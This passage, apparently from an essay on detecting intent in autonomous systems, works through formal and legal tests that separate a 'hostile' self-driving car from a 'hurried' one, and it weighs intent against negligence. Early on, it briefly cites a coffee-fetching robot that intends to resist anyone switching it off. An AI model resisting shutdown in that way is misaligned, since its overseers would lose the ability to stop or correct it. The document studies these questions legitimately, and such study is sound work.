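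Ward and colleagues' definition gets both cases right. The sleeping user would "watch" under any policy, so the outcome does not need to be fixed there, and the definition excludes that setting. They also prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in its own model of the world.

They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph contains a path from the decision to the outcome and on to the agent's utility. In the hurried car's graph, no path leads from the collision to punctuality, so an engineer who knows the reward function can rule out an intended collision without running a simulation. If a path does exist, the agent may or may not have intended the outcome. The same rule applies to means as well as ends. If a robot's plan for fetching coffee requires it to get the beans, operate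 the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, the robot intends all of these steps.

### Fixing the collision, then the arrival time

To apply the test to the two cars, we first hold the collision fixed, so that whatever other policy the car follows, the pedestrian gets hit on exactly those approaches where policy A would have hit them. Then we lift that constraint and hold punctual arrival fixed instead. The table compares A with the best alternative policy in each case.

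| What is fixed | Hostile car: A | Hostile car: best alternative | Hurried car: A | Hurried car: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The collision | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Punctual arrival | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |

If the collision is held fixed, every policy is as good as A for the hostile car, so the hostile car intends the collision. The hurried car still needs to go fast, so it does not. If punctual arrival is held fixed instead, every policy is as good as A for the hurried car but not for the hostile one, so only the hurried car intends to arrive on time. The definition therefore separates two cars that the intention quotient does not distinguish, but only because we know how each car scores its outcomes.

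Fixing one outcome at a time can miss intended outcomes. Suppose a third car gets one point for a collision and another for arriving on time, so policy A is worth 1.72. The best alternative to A is worth 0.92 with only the collision fixed and 1.18 with only punctual arrival fixed. Both values are below 1.72, so an investigator who tests each outcome separately would conclude that the car intends neither. Fixing both together makes every policy worth 1.72, which shows that the car intends both.

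The same would be true if the collision were worth only a hundredth of a point, because a car that was already certain to be on time would still choose the policy that hits more people. Under this definition, a very slight preference counts as much as a strong one. This is a problem for trained systems, where a small reward for collisions could be a by-product of training.

Because of how Ward and colleagues' definition treats settings, the hostile car doesn't "intentionally cause" every collision it tries to bring about. It hits about 720 pedestrians in a thousand approaches. Assume that D, the most careful driver, would have hit about 20 of the same people. Those 20 collisions would have happened under every policy, so under the definition the hostile car intentionally causes only the other 700. A court would probably reject this distinction, since the car was trying to hit all 720 and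 couldn't have known which collisions were unavoidable.

Ties between policies can also change the result. If the hostile car could also achieve 0.72 by swerving, swerving would be as good as policy A even with nothing fixed. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the car would then intend nothing if the reference set included swerving. Ward and colleagues' wording seems to allow a comparison with one alternative at a time, so comparing A with D would still reveal the intention. Their recommender example also depends on this reading, unless its reference set leaves out the helpful policy, which ties with the addictive one.

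Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, makes a more basic objection: Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach needs utilities for situations that make no sense. For example, it needs the value to a bomber of an insurance payout for a destroyed plane when the plane never exploded. Holding the collision at the crossing fixed creates a similar problem, because it describes a world where a slow, braking car hits pedestrians as often as a fast, accelerating one. The utility of that world is easy to calculate for a car with a simple points system, but it may have no clear value for a network that has never encountered such a situation.

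### Testing for a change of policy

Ward and colleagues provide a version of the test that relies on behaviour, which an investigator can use without knowing a car's utility function. They treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, which produces a policy for any given version of the environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes its policy. As before, the sets of outcomes and settings must contain nothing unnecessary. This version uses a model of the world as it really is, so the investigator doesn't need access to the agent's beliefs either.

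Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree under two conditions. One is that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning it picks a best policy in every version of the environment. A badly trained car might change its policy because it handles the new situation poorly, and the investigator would then mistake that error for an aim.

The other condition is that the agent prefers its policy to the alternative only when the policy is strictly better. This matters for the hostile car, because once the collision is certain, all policies are worth 0.72 and the car has no reason to stop accelerating. If it keeps accelerating, the investigator will see no change and wrongly conclude that the collision was not an aim. A small penalty for driving fast, such as one for fuel use, would break the tie and make the car slow down.

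The test can't be applied to Driver A as described so far, because Driver A is a fixed table of two states and two actions, and neither state indicates that an outcome is certain. The test needs a car that can detect the change, such as a planner that reads its arrival deadline. Giving that car an extra ten minutes should make the hurried version slow down and leave the hostile version unaffected. Otherwise, engineers could retrain the car in the changed environment, but this shows what its reward and training process favour and may not show what the original network was doing.

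A guaranteed collision is harder to stage. In a simulator, another vehicle could hit the pedestrian whatever the car did. This would achieve the car's aim if that aim was for the pedestrian to be hurt, but not if the car was rewarded only for its own collisions. The investigator would therefore have to try both versions, one in which another vehicle hits the pedestrian and one in which the car itself does.

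Ward and colleagues acknowledge that almost anything that adapts can count as having intent under the behavioural definition. They consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational, utility-maximising agent. They have tried it on game-playing agents and GPT-4.

### Virtual certainty in *R v Woollin*

These tests treat the hurried car's collision as a side effect, however likely it is. English criminal law can treat a side effect as intended if the person knew it was virtually certain, which is called oblique intent. Ashton uses an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he doesn't intend their deaths,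 but an English court can still convict him of murder.

In *R v Woollin*, the leading English case, a father threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. According to e-lawresources, the trial judge told the jury that they could find an intention to cause serious injury if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The jury convicted him of murder, but in 1998 the House of Lords quashed that conviction and substituted one for manslaughter.

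In the passage quoted in Legum's *R v. Woollin*, Lord Steyn held that the phrase "substantial risk" "blurred the line between intention and recklessness", and therefore between murder and manslaughter. Under the direction that came out of the case, jurors may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

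Lawyers still disagree about whether foreseeing a virtually certain result is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn said the effect of the earlier direction in *R v Nedrick* was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 Interactive key cases* summarises a Court of Appeal decision that foresight of virtually certain death doesn't necessarily amount to an intention to kill, though a jury could infer that intention from it. The court added that there was very little difference between the two views on such facts. The difference could matter more for a machine, because investigators might be able to prove from a log that it predicted the death and still be unsure of its aim.

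Ashton's formal definition of oblique intent starts from an agent that directly intends some result. The agent also obliquely intends a separate side effect if either of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and the success of the intended result

The second probability covers unreliable plans. Suppose the bomb on the plane has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, so the first probability is low. But if the bomber achieves his aim, the plane explodes and everyone on it dies, so the second probability is 1 and he obliquely intends the deaths. The bomb's unreliability doesn't excuse him, just as poor aim doesn't excuse Ashton's distant assassin. The second probability follows a Law Commission proposal to ask what would happen if the defendant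 succeeded in his purpose.

Neither probability depends on the agent's utility function. An investigator needs to know that the agent was aiming at something else but, for the first probability, doesn't need to know what that aim was. Ashton thinks oblique intent may matter more than direct intent for algorithms, because an algorithm that pursues a goal single-mindedly seems more likely to cause crimes as side effects than to aim at them.

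Ashton excludes the opposite of what the agent intends from oblique intent. Without this exclusion, the robot surgeon could obliquely intend its patient's death, since death was the likely result of operating. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued for a similar exception in the case of a father who throws his child from a burning building. The father knows the fall will badly injure the child, but also knows the child will die if it stays inside.

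The formula measures how likely the side effect is after the action, but not whether the action made it more likely. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who carries out a plan today obliquely intends tomorrow's sunrise. On the icy road, a car that brakes in s2 for a red light further on still has a 0.89 chance of hitting the pedestrian, so with C at 0.85 the formula would count the collision as obliquely intended. Ashton's less formal definition avoids this by requiring the action to *cause* the side effect. Anyone using the formula should add that requirement, or at least check that the agent had enough agency to make a difference.

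### Why 0.72 suggests recklessness

The hurried car's collision probability is 0.72 on both of Ashton's measures. Policy A always gets the car there on time, so assuming success doesn't change the probability. Ashton doesn't set a value for C, and "virtual certainty" has no agreed number, but 0.72 hardly qualifies, since in 28 of every 100 approaches the car does what it planned and nobody gets hurt, without any unforeseen intervention.

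A 72 per cent chance of hitting someone is a substantial risk, and arriving on time doesn't justify it. If the car was aware of the risk and went ahead, it was reckless. The judge in *Woollin* mistakenly treated awareness of a substantial risk as enough for intention, and inferring the hurried car's intent from the 72 per cent figure would repeat that mistake.

The argument depends on the car having been aware of the risk, but the figure of 0.72 comes from the investigator's model. If the car's own software put the risk at one in a thousand, the car didn't consciously disregard anything, and the investigator should instead ask whether somebody built it carelessly. If the software had predicted a near-certain collision, the case for oblique intent would be much stronger, although the English direction also requires the harm to have been virtually certain in fact.

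Whether a collision is obliquely intended also depends on which decision is examined, so an investigator should specify the decision. When the car accelerates in s2, the pedestrian is already in the road and the probability of a collision has risen to 0.9. The collision would be obliquely intended if the threshold C were 0.85, but not if it were 0.95. If a dense crowd filled the road, as in the case of the driver late for a ferry, accelerating might hit someone 999 times in a thousand. The hurried car would have the same aim, but it would obliquely intend the collision at either threshold.

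The number of approaches also has to stay fixed, because even careful driver D will almost certainly hit someone eventually. If investigators applied the threshold to a whole fleet over a year, practically every car that hits someone would count as obliquely intending to. Judging each approach separately avoids this, but ignores that a company with thousands of cars can predict its yearly collisions quite well.

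None of this excuses the hostile car, which directly intended the collision because its aim was to hit the pedestrian. That would still be true if the probability of collision had been 0.02 instead of 0.72. The probability matters for deciding between oblique intent and recklessness, which an investigator only needs to do after finding that the collision wasn't an aim.

### What people call intentional

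Jurors may not keep aims and side effects apart in this way. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) tested how people describe side effects by giving them a short story about a company. In the version reproduced in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008), a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

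Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Knobe reports that 82 per cent of those who read the "harm" version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read the "help" version said he helped it intentionally.

Like the hurried car, the chairman wants one thing and is indifferent to a side effect he foresees. By Ward and colleagues' test, he intends neither the harm nor the help, because he would still want the profit if either were guaranteed to happen anyway. Foresight can't explain the gap of 59 percentage points, since he is told about the effect just as plainly in both stories. The stories differ in whether the effect is good or bad.

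Knobe concludes that moral considerations play an important part in how people use the word "intentionally". Adams and Steadman accept that people talk this way, but doubt that it reveals people's concept of intentional action. They suggest that people may say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally simply to blame him. A review, *The Knobe Effect*, similarly divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't, and finds problems with both.

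The stories also add a detail to Knobe's abstract description of the case, in which the chairman simply believes that the programme will have some other effect and doesn't care about it. In the stories, somebody tells him about the effect and he brushes this aside. Some participants may have been reacting to that, since dismissing a warning about harm makes a person look callous, while dismissing news of a benefit just makes him look greedy.

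The question was also whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, not whether he acted *with the intention* of harming it. Like the man at the poisoned pump, he could have caused the harm intentionally without acting with the intention of causing it, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't show that people thought he was aiming at the harm.

This complicates Cano Córdoba's suggestion of checking intention scores against people's judgements. If his method gave the hurried car a low score and most people said it hit the pedestrian intentionally, they might be reacting to how bad the collision was, and their disagreement with the score would be weak evidence about the method. Researchers could improve the check by including harmless and beneficial side effects with the same causal structure, and by asking people directly what the car was trying to achieve. Knobe's participants judged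 a human chairman, so researchers would also need to find out whether people judge cars the same way.

Knobe writes that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on what is intentional. In a murder trial, however, ordinary usage comes close to settling the question, because the House of Lords has told judges to avoid explaining intent and leave it to the jury's good sense. This could work against the maker of the hurried car if jurors call the collision intentional because it appalls them. An expert witness could help by separately answering two factual questions: whether the car would have driven differently with more time, and what probability it assigned to a collision when it accelerated.

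## Comparing intent with rival explanations of the same behaviour

A car's behaviour is evidence of intent only if that behaviour is more likely when the car is aiming at the harm than under some other explanation, such as haste, a slip by a careful driver, or a program with no goals. An investigator who thinks that accelerating in s2 supports intent therefore has to name the alternative. The usual measure is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the behaviour under one explanation divided by its probability under another.

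Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate the intention quotient from collision probabilities alone, without considering any rival explanation, so it is not a likelihood ratio. It isn't a probability of intent either, because that would also depend on how common hostile cars are.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an investigator has to predict what a car with a given goal would do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a way to do this, which they use to explain how people read one another's goals. An observer imagines how someone with each possible goal would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions:

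P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the actions. The term before it assumes that people plan well but not perfectly, choosing each action with a probability given by the *softmax* rule:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

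An action's value is how well it serves the goal, and β sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always picks the best action.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was going around a wall, they gave two of the goals similar ratings, because the dot was on the shortest path to both. Once the dot passed the wall and turned towards one of those two goals, the uncertainty disappeared.

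In another version the wall had a gap, but the dot made the same movements as before and went around the wall. People then doubted much earlier that it was heading for the goal behind the wall, since a dot heading there would have taken the short cut through the gap.

The model that best matched these ratings allowed the dot to change its goal. But the researchers had told participants that every dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The experiment therefore shows how people decide which goal a dot has, but not whether they can recognise when something has no goal. The model also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, so it would give the wrong result for a car whose cameras had missed a pedestrian.

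### What one acceleration is worth

Suppose three cars reach s2 and choose by the softmax rule with a sharpness of 5. The hostile car scores each action by the probability of a collision, the careful car by the probability of avoiding one, and the hurried car by the probability of arriving on time. In the earlier comparison with the hostile car, braking made the hurried car certain to be late. Here, the hurried car arrives on time with probability 0.9 if it accelerates and 0.3 if it brakes.

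| Car | Value of accelerating | Value of braking | Probability of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.982 |
| Hurried | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.953 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

If the car accelerates, the likelihood ratio favours the hostile explanation over the careful one by 0.982 / 0.018, or about 55 to 1. It favours the hostile explanation over the hurried one by only 1.03 to 1, which is practically no evidence. If braking made the hurried car certain to be late, the ratio would be 0.99 to 1, very slightly in favour of the hurried explanation.

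A ratio of 55 to 1 doesn't by itself make it likely that the car is hostile. If 9,900 careful cars, 99 hurried cars and one hostile car reached s2, about 178 of the careful cars, 94 of the hurried cars and the hostile car would accelerate. Only about 0.4 per cent of the accelerating cars would be hostile, although all of them would have a quotient of 1 in that state. This mix of cars is invented, but hostile cars are presumably rare, and a court that ignored their rarity would greatly overestimate the probability of intent.

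The figure of 55 also depends on the sharpness, β. When there are two actions, the ratio between the hostile and careful explanations is exp(β × the difference in collision probability). In s2 the difference is 0.8, so the ratio is 2.2 with a sharpness of 1 and nearly 3,000 with a sharpness of 10. Finding the right value for a particular car requires studying how it behaves elsewhere. The ratio between the hostile and hurried explanations varies less, and stays below 1.09 at any sharpness as long as both cars have the same one.

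In s2, agency equals the difference in collision probability. This gives some support to Cano Córdoba's use of agency as a measure of confidence. On the icy road, where the difference is only 0.01, the quotient for accelerating is still 1, but the likelihood ratio falls to 1.05.

Repeating the same test does little to distinguish a hostile car from a hurried one. After ten independent accelerations the ratio is still only 1.36 to 1. After a hundred it is about 21 to 1, but only because both cars have the same sharpness, which makes the hurried car brake slightly more often. A hurried car with a sharpness of 6.67 would accelerate exactly as often as the hostile car, so repeating the test would never distinguish them. And if the car follows a fixed table of actions, a second acceleration in the same state provides no further evidence.

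### Many goals, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, also has to deal with rival explanations, because many reward functions usually fit the same policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem by Ng and Russell, which states that a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a:

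(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The condition means that no action can have a higher long-run value than the policy's action. Each observation of the policy therefore narrows the set of possible rewards but usually leaves more than one.

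At the crossing, the conclusion about intent can depend on which states the model includes. If the states record only whether there was a collision, the condition in s2 becomes that a collision is worth at least as much as a safe crossing. Every reward function that makes accelerating optimal then either favours the collision or is indifferent to it. This doesn't rule out haste, because the model can't represent it. Once the states include arrival time, a reward for punctuality also explains the acceleration.

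Amin and Singh separate ambiguities that no experiment can remove from those that more experiments can. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policy is optimal, so these differences don't matter. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, so observation alone can never exclude it. The softmax rule makes this reward easier to test, because an indifferent car would accelerate half the time. Ten independent accelerations would therefore favour hostility over indifference by about 850 to 1. The ambiguity that matters in a harm inquiry is between rewards that make the same policy optimal in one environment but different policies optimal in another.

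More data from the same environment may not settle which explanation is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. Similarly, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method based on softmax policies cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same softmax policy.

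That work also notes that finding the exact reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, predicting collisions at this crossing doesn't require knowing whether the car is hostile or hurried, but a court needs to know, and so does an engineer who has to predict what the car will do on another road.

### An empty lane

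The investigator therefore needs a scenario in which a hostile agent and a hurried one would choose different actions. Suppose there is an empty lane beside the car in s2. Changing lanes takes the car around the pedestrian with only a 0.02 chance of a collision. The car then has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time, the same as if it accelerated straight ahead. Braking still gives a 0.1 chance of a collision and a 0.3 chance of arriving on time.

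The hostile car now has no reason to change lanes. The hurried car is indifferent between the two lanes, so it goes straight, in the pedestrian's lane, about half the time. Changing lanes therefore favours haste over hostility by about 41 to 1, while going straight favours hostility by only 2 to 1.

A better test gives the hurried car a reason to leave its lane. Suppose everything else is unchanged, but roadworks beyond the crossing cut the car's chance of arriving on time to 0.3 if it goes straight.

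| Scenario | Hostile car accelerates straight ahead | Hurried car accelerates straight ahead | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other lane | 0.982 | 0.953 | 1.03 |
| Empty lane, equally quick | 0.970 | 0.488 | 2.0 |
| Empty lane, own lane blocked further on | 0.970 | 0.045 | 21 |

A car that still drives at the pedestrian instead of taking the empty lane gives up its best chance of arriving on time. This one choice is about as strong evidence for hostility over haste as a hundred independent accelerations in the original s2, for the same reason that the gap in the wall was informative. But it is evidence only against haste, because a car that can't detect the empty lane would also go straight. The investigator should therefore first check that the car changes lanes around an obstacle such as a parked van.

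Amin and Singh justify this approach in general. They prove that an experimenter who can freely change how actions lead from state to state can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy. Both results assume that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward everywhere. Both assumptions may fail for a trained car on a road unlike any it has seen, so small changes to the original crossing are safer than elaborate traps.

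### Agents and devices

All these comparisons assume that the car has some goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it makes sense to describe a system in terms of goals at all. Their alternative is a *device*, which simply maps inputs to outputs, like "if there is a wall in front, turn". They intend this as a formal version of Dennett's contrast between physical and intentional explanations. With equal priors for the two descriptions, Bayes' rule gives:

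P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average. For agents, it covers a list of goals and a range of error rates, because real agents sometimes choose badly. For devices, it covers all the rules that link what the system has just sensed and done to what it does next. The inputs are a record of observations and actions, a list of goals, and a model of the environment for working out the best action for each goal.

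Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each description gives to the whole path, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
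| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The clear cases give the expected results, but the researchers steered the triangle themselves and did not compare those results with human judgements.

For the random path, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, even though neither description fits well, because it considers only two options. The result also depends on which kinds of agent are considered. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description scored 92.14 if goals had to stay fixed, worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower scores are better). When the researchers allowed goals to change, the agent description scored 30.30, and the triangle was classified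 as an agent. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions and call the probability subjective.

Their formulas give driver A a 0.57 probability of being an agent, based on one approach through s1 and s2 with collision and avoidance as the possible goals. Careful driver D gets the same probability, while B and C get 0.40 because each makes one choice that favours a collision and one that doesn't. The method therefore doesn't measure hostility. It could help an investigator decide whether to look for goals at all, though two decisions are far too few for that.

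### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a particular goal predicts a system's behaviour compared with random choice. For every level of success that is possible at the goal, they construct the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a Markov decision process, these are softmax policies of different sharpness that take later decisions into account. The measure, which they call MEG, uses whichever of them predicts the system best:

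MEG = maximum over these policies of the expected sum of [log P(action | state) − log(1 / number of actions)]

The expectation is over what the system actually does, and the sum is over its decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one that moves at random scores 0.

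The method needs the system's policy or recordings of its behaviour, a candidate goal, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment. If the goal is unknown, an algorithm searches a class of goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. The search may miss the best goal, so the result is a lower bound on how well a goal in that class can predict the behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could choose the goal, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the larger target, which looked like a narrower and more difficult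 goal.

The measure can't separate the rival explanations in s2. A car that always accelerates there scores 0.69 for the goal of colliding and 0.69 for the goal of arriving on time, since accelerating is the best action for both. It also scores 0.69 for the goal of *avoiding* a collision, because MEG gives the worst possible policy for a goal the same score as the best. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance. That would rule out the goal of avoiding a collision, but the goals of colliding and arriving on time would still have the same score.

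MEG also doesn't measure how much is at stake in a choice. Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change it, which is sensible because units of utility are arbitrary. But as a result, a car that always accelerates on the icy road scores 0.69 for colliding, even though accelerating adds only one percentage point to the risk. If accelerating added no risk, the score would be 0. Investigators should therefore report agency alongside MEG.

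One of their theorems could be useful when harm is a means to something else. Suppose a car stages crashes for insurance money, and its choices affect the payout only through the impact. The car must then be at least as goal-directed towards the impact as towards the payout, provided the investigator considers every possible goal over the impact and every possible goal over the payout. So an investigator who never learns of the insurance policy could still find evidence that the impact mattered.

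The researchers concede that the result depends heavily on which variables the investigator includes. Leaving out the car's real goal, for example, may make the score misleadingly low. They also warn that the measure may be impossible to compute for large systems, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations.

### Can anyone measure this objectively?

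*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such measures only describe how well a model fits a system and cannot reveal an objective property. In one example, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero when a system can't affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This seems a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because behaviour in a maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

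The objection about the granularity of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A car that steers at a pedestrian may be targeting that person, any pedestrian, or anything that moves, and all three goals would lead to the same crash. Testing the car in more scenarios can distinguish some of these goals, but there will always be finer distinctions. Someone investigating the harm doesn't need to settle them all, because a car that targets anything that moves still targeted the pedestrian. An engineer would want to know which goal the car had before repairing it.

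They also object that these models usually treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially. A pedestrian who waits to see whether the car slows down creates the same problem.

Looking inside a system may not easily show whether it intended harm. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. They did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that very different internals can serve the same goal. But sorting data points is a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal, and the failure may come from the classifiers they used to analyse the weights.

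They propose running agents in realistic simulations and watching how patterns such as persistence develop, without first specifying a goal. An investigator could learn a lot this way. But to decide whether a car's persistence points to hostility or haste, the investigator would still have to work out what each explanation predicts.

### Five dimensions without goals

Pandžić and colleagues try to recognise intentional action without a list of goals. They take five features from neuroscientific models of intention and express them using information theory. Several of the measures use *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

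| Dimension | What the measure captures | Value for intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Uncertainty about the next action, given current events: H(A \| E) | high |
| Control | Events that made the chosen action less likely: log₂[p(a \| e) / p(a)] below zero | several such events |
| Memory | Mutual information between past actions and the next one | high |
| Endogeny | Mutual information between any single event and the next action, given the previous action | close to zero |
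| Complexity | Information that events give about the next action only when taken together | high |

The control measure is meant to capture resistance to distraction, as when someone on the way to work sees a 20-dollar bill on the ground and walks on. The standard example of complexity is a logic gate that returns "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An observer learns nothing about the result from one input but can work it out from both. No single dimension is enough to establish intent. Someone who picks actions by throwing a die has a lot of conflict, for example, but doesn't usually intend the particular action that comes up.

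An analyst would estimate the probabilities from records of events and actions. The method assumes that these probabilities stay the same over time and that the analyst already knows the boundary between the agent and its environment.

Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the account empirically. They offer only predictions for four kinds of artificial agent: random, reflex, model-free and model-based. They expect the model-based agent, which plans ahead, to score highest on memory, endogeny and complexity. They also predict low endogeny for the random agent, but their formula seems to imply high endogeny. No event helps to predict a random action, so the mutual information between event and action is zero, as they require for an intentional action.

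The crossing raises a more serious problem. Driver A follows a fixed policy, so anyone who knows the state knows what it will do, and its conflict score is zero. A car that drove at every pedestrian it saw would also score zero. Reliably pursuing a harmful goal would therefore count against intent on this dimension, although it raises the score on the other measures.

Even if experiments support the account, it reveals almost nothing about what an agent's goals are. It might show that a car acted intentionally, but the hurried car may well have acted intentionally too. To find out whether the car was trying to hit the pedestrian or to save time, an investigator would still need a test like the empty lane.

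## Telling negligence from accident

Cano Córdoba and colleagues want to distinguish negligent designs from intended harm and accidents, but none of their three verdicts identifies negligence. A careless agent and an unlucky one can both show evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Cano Córdoba presents the thesis version of the method as useful for determining responsibility when autonomous systems cause unintended harm. Those are the cases where investigators most need to distinguish negligence from accident.

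Drivers B and D both get the verdict of non-intentional behaviour, but B's fast approach raises the probability of a collision from 0.02 to 0.08. In a thousand approaches, B hits about 60 more people than D. To decide whether those 60 collisions are negligence, an investigator needs three facts that the intention quotient doesn't include: what the risk was worth to B, how badly the collisions hurt people, and whether anyone could have foreseen them.

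### Control, foresight and precautions

Nobody is negligent for a risk they could not have changed, so an investigator should start by finding out who had control. If B's software can choose its speed in s1, the choice to go fast is part of its policy. If the manufacturer fixed that speed, the investigator should examine the manufacturer's decision instead. Even when the software does choose, people trained, tested and released it, so the same test can also apply to their earlier decisions.

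Intention depends on what the agent believed, but a negligent person may never have noticed the risk, so we have to decide which probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who drinks several bottles of beer, drives off and runs over a pedestrian. He may have thought an accident unlikely, but we don't want to judge him by that estimate. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor honestly believed the drug was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read the literature that warned about it. In their view, we should judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it.

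A car's software may similarly put the risk at the crossing at one in a thousand because its developers never tested it near pedestrians. The investigator should then use the estimate that reasonable testing would have produced. Ashton thinks an algorithm could conceivably misjudge likelihoods as a way of not directly intending a crime. That might defeat a charge that depends on the algorithm's own foresight, but it doesn't help a manufacturer accused of negligence, because the poor foresight may itself be negligent.

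The opposite danger is using too much information. After a crash, everyone knows that a pedestrian was in the road. The figure of 0.08 is fair to B only if someone could have estimated it before the crash.

The investigator can then list the precautions that would have lowered the risk. This list should include driving policies that no real car follows, because every manufacturer's cars might be driving too fast past crossings. Leaving such policies out makes sense when measuring intention, but it could hide negligence. The list should also include precautions that the car itself could not take, such as better brakes or a different route.

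### The Hand formula

Every precaution costs something, so leaving one out isn't always negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly at fault for leaving a barge unattended before it broke loose. He compared the burden of taking a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Since a precaution seldom removes the whole risk, the comparison works better with the reduction in probability. Leaving out a precaution is then negligent if:

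Cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

At the crossing, approaching slowly reduces the probability of a collision by 0.06. We count the delay as a loss of 1 unit and compare a minor injury with a serious one.

| Harm from a collision | Expected harm avoided by going slowly | Cost of the delay | Is it negligent to go fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1 | no |
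| 100 | 6 | 1 | yes |

The answer changes at a harm of about 16.7, where the two sides are equal. An investigator who used B's total risk of 0.08 would put that point at 12.5. If the harm was 15, the investigator would wrongly find B negligent, even though going slowly would have avoided only 0.9 units of expected harm.

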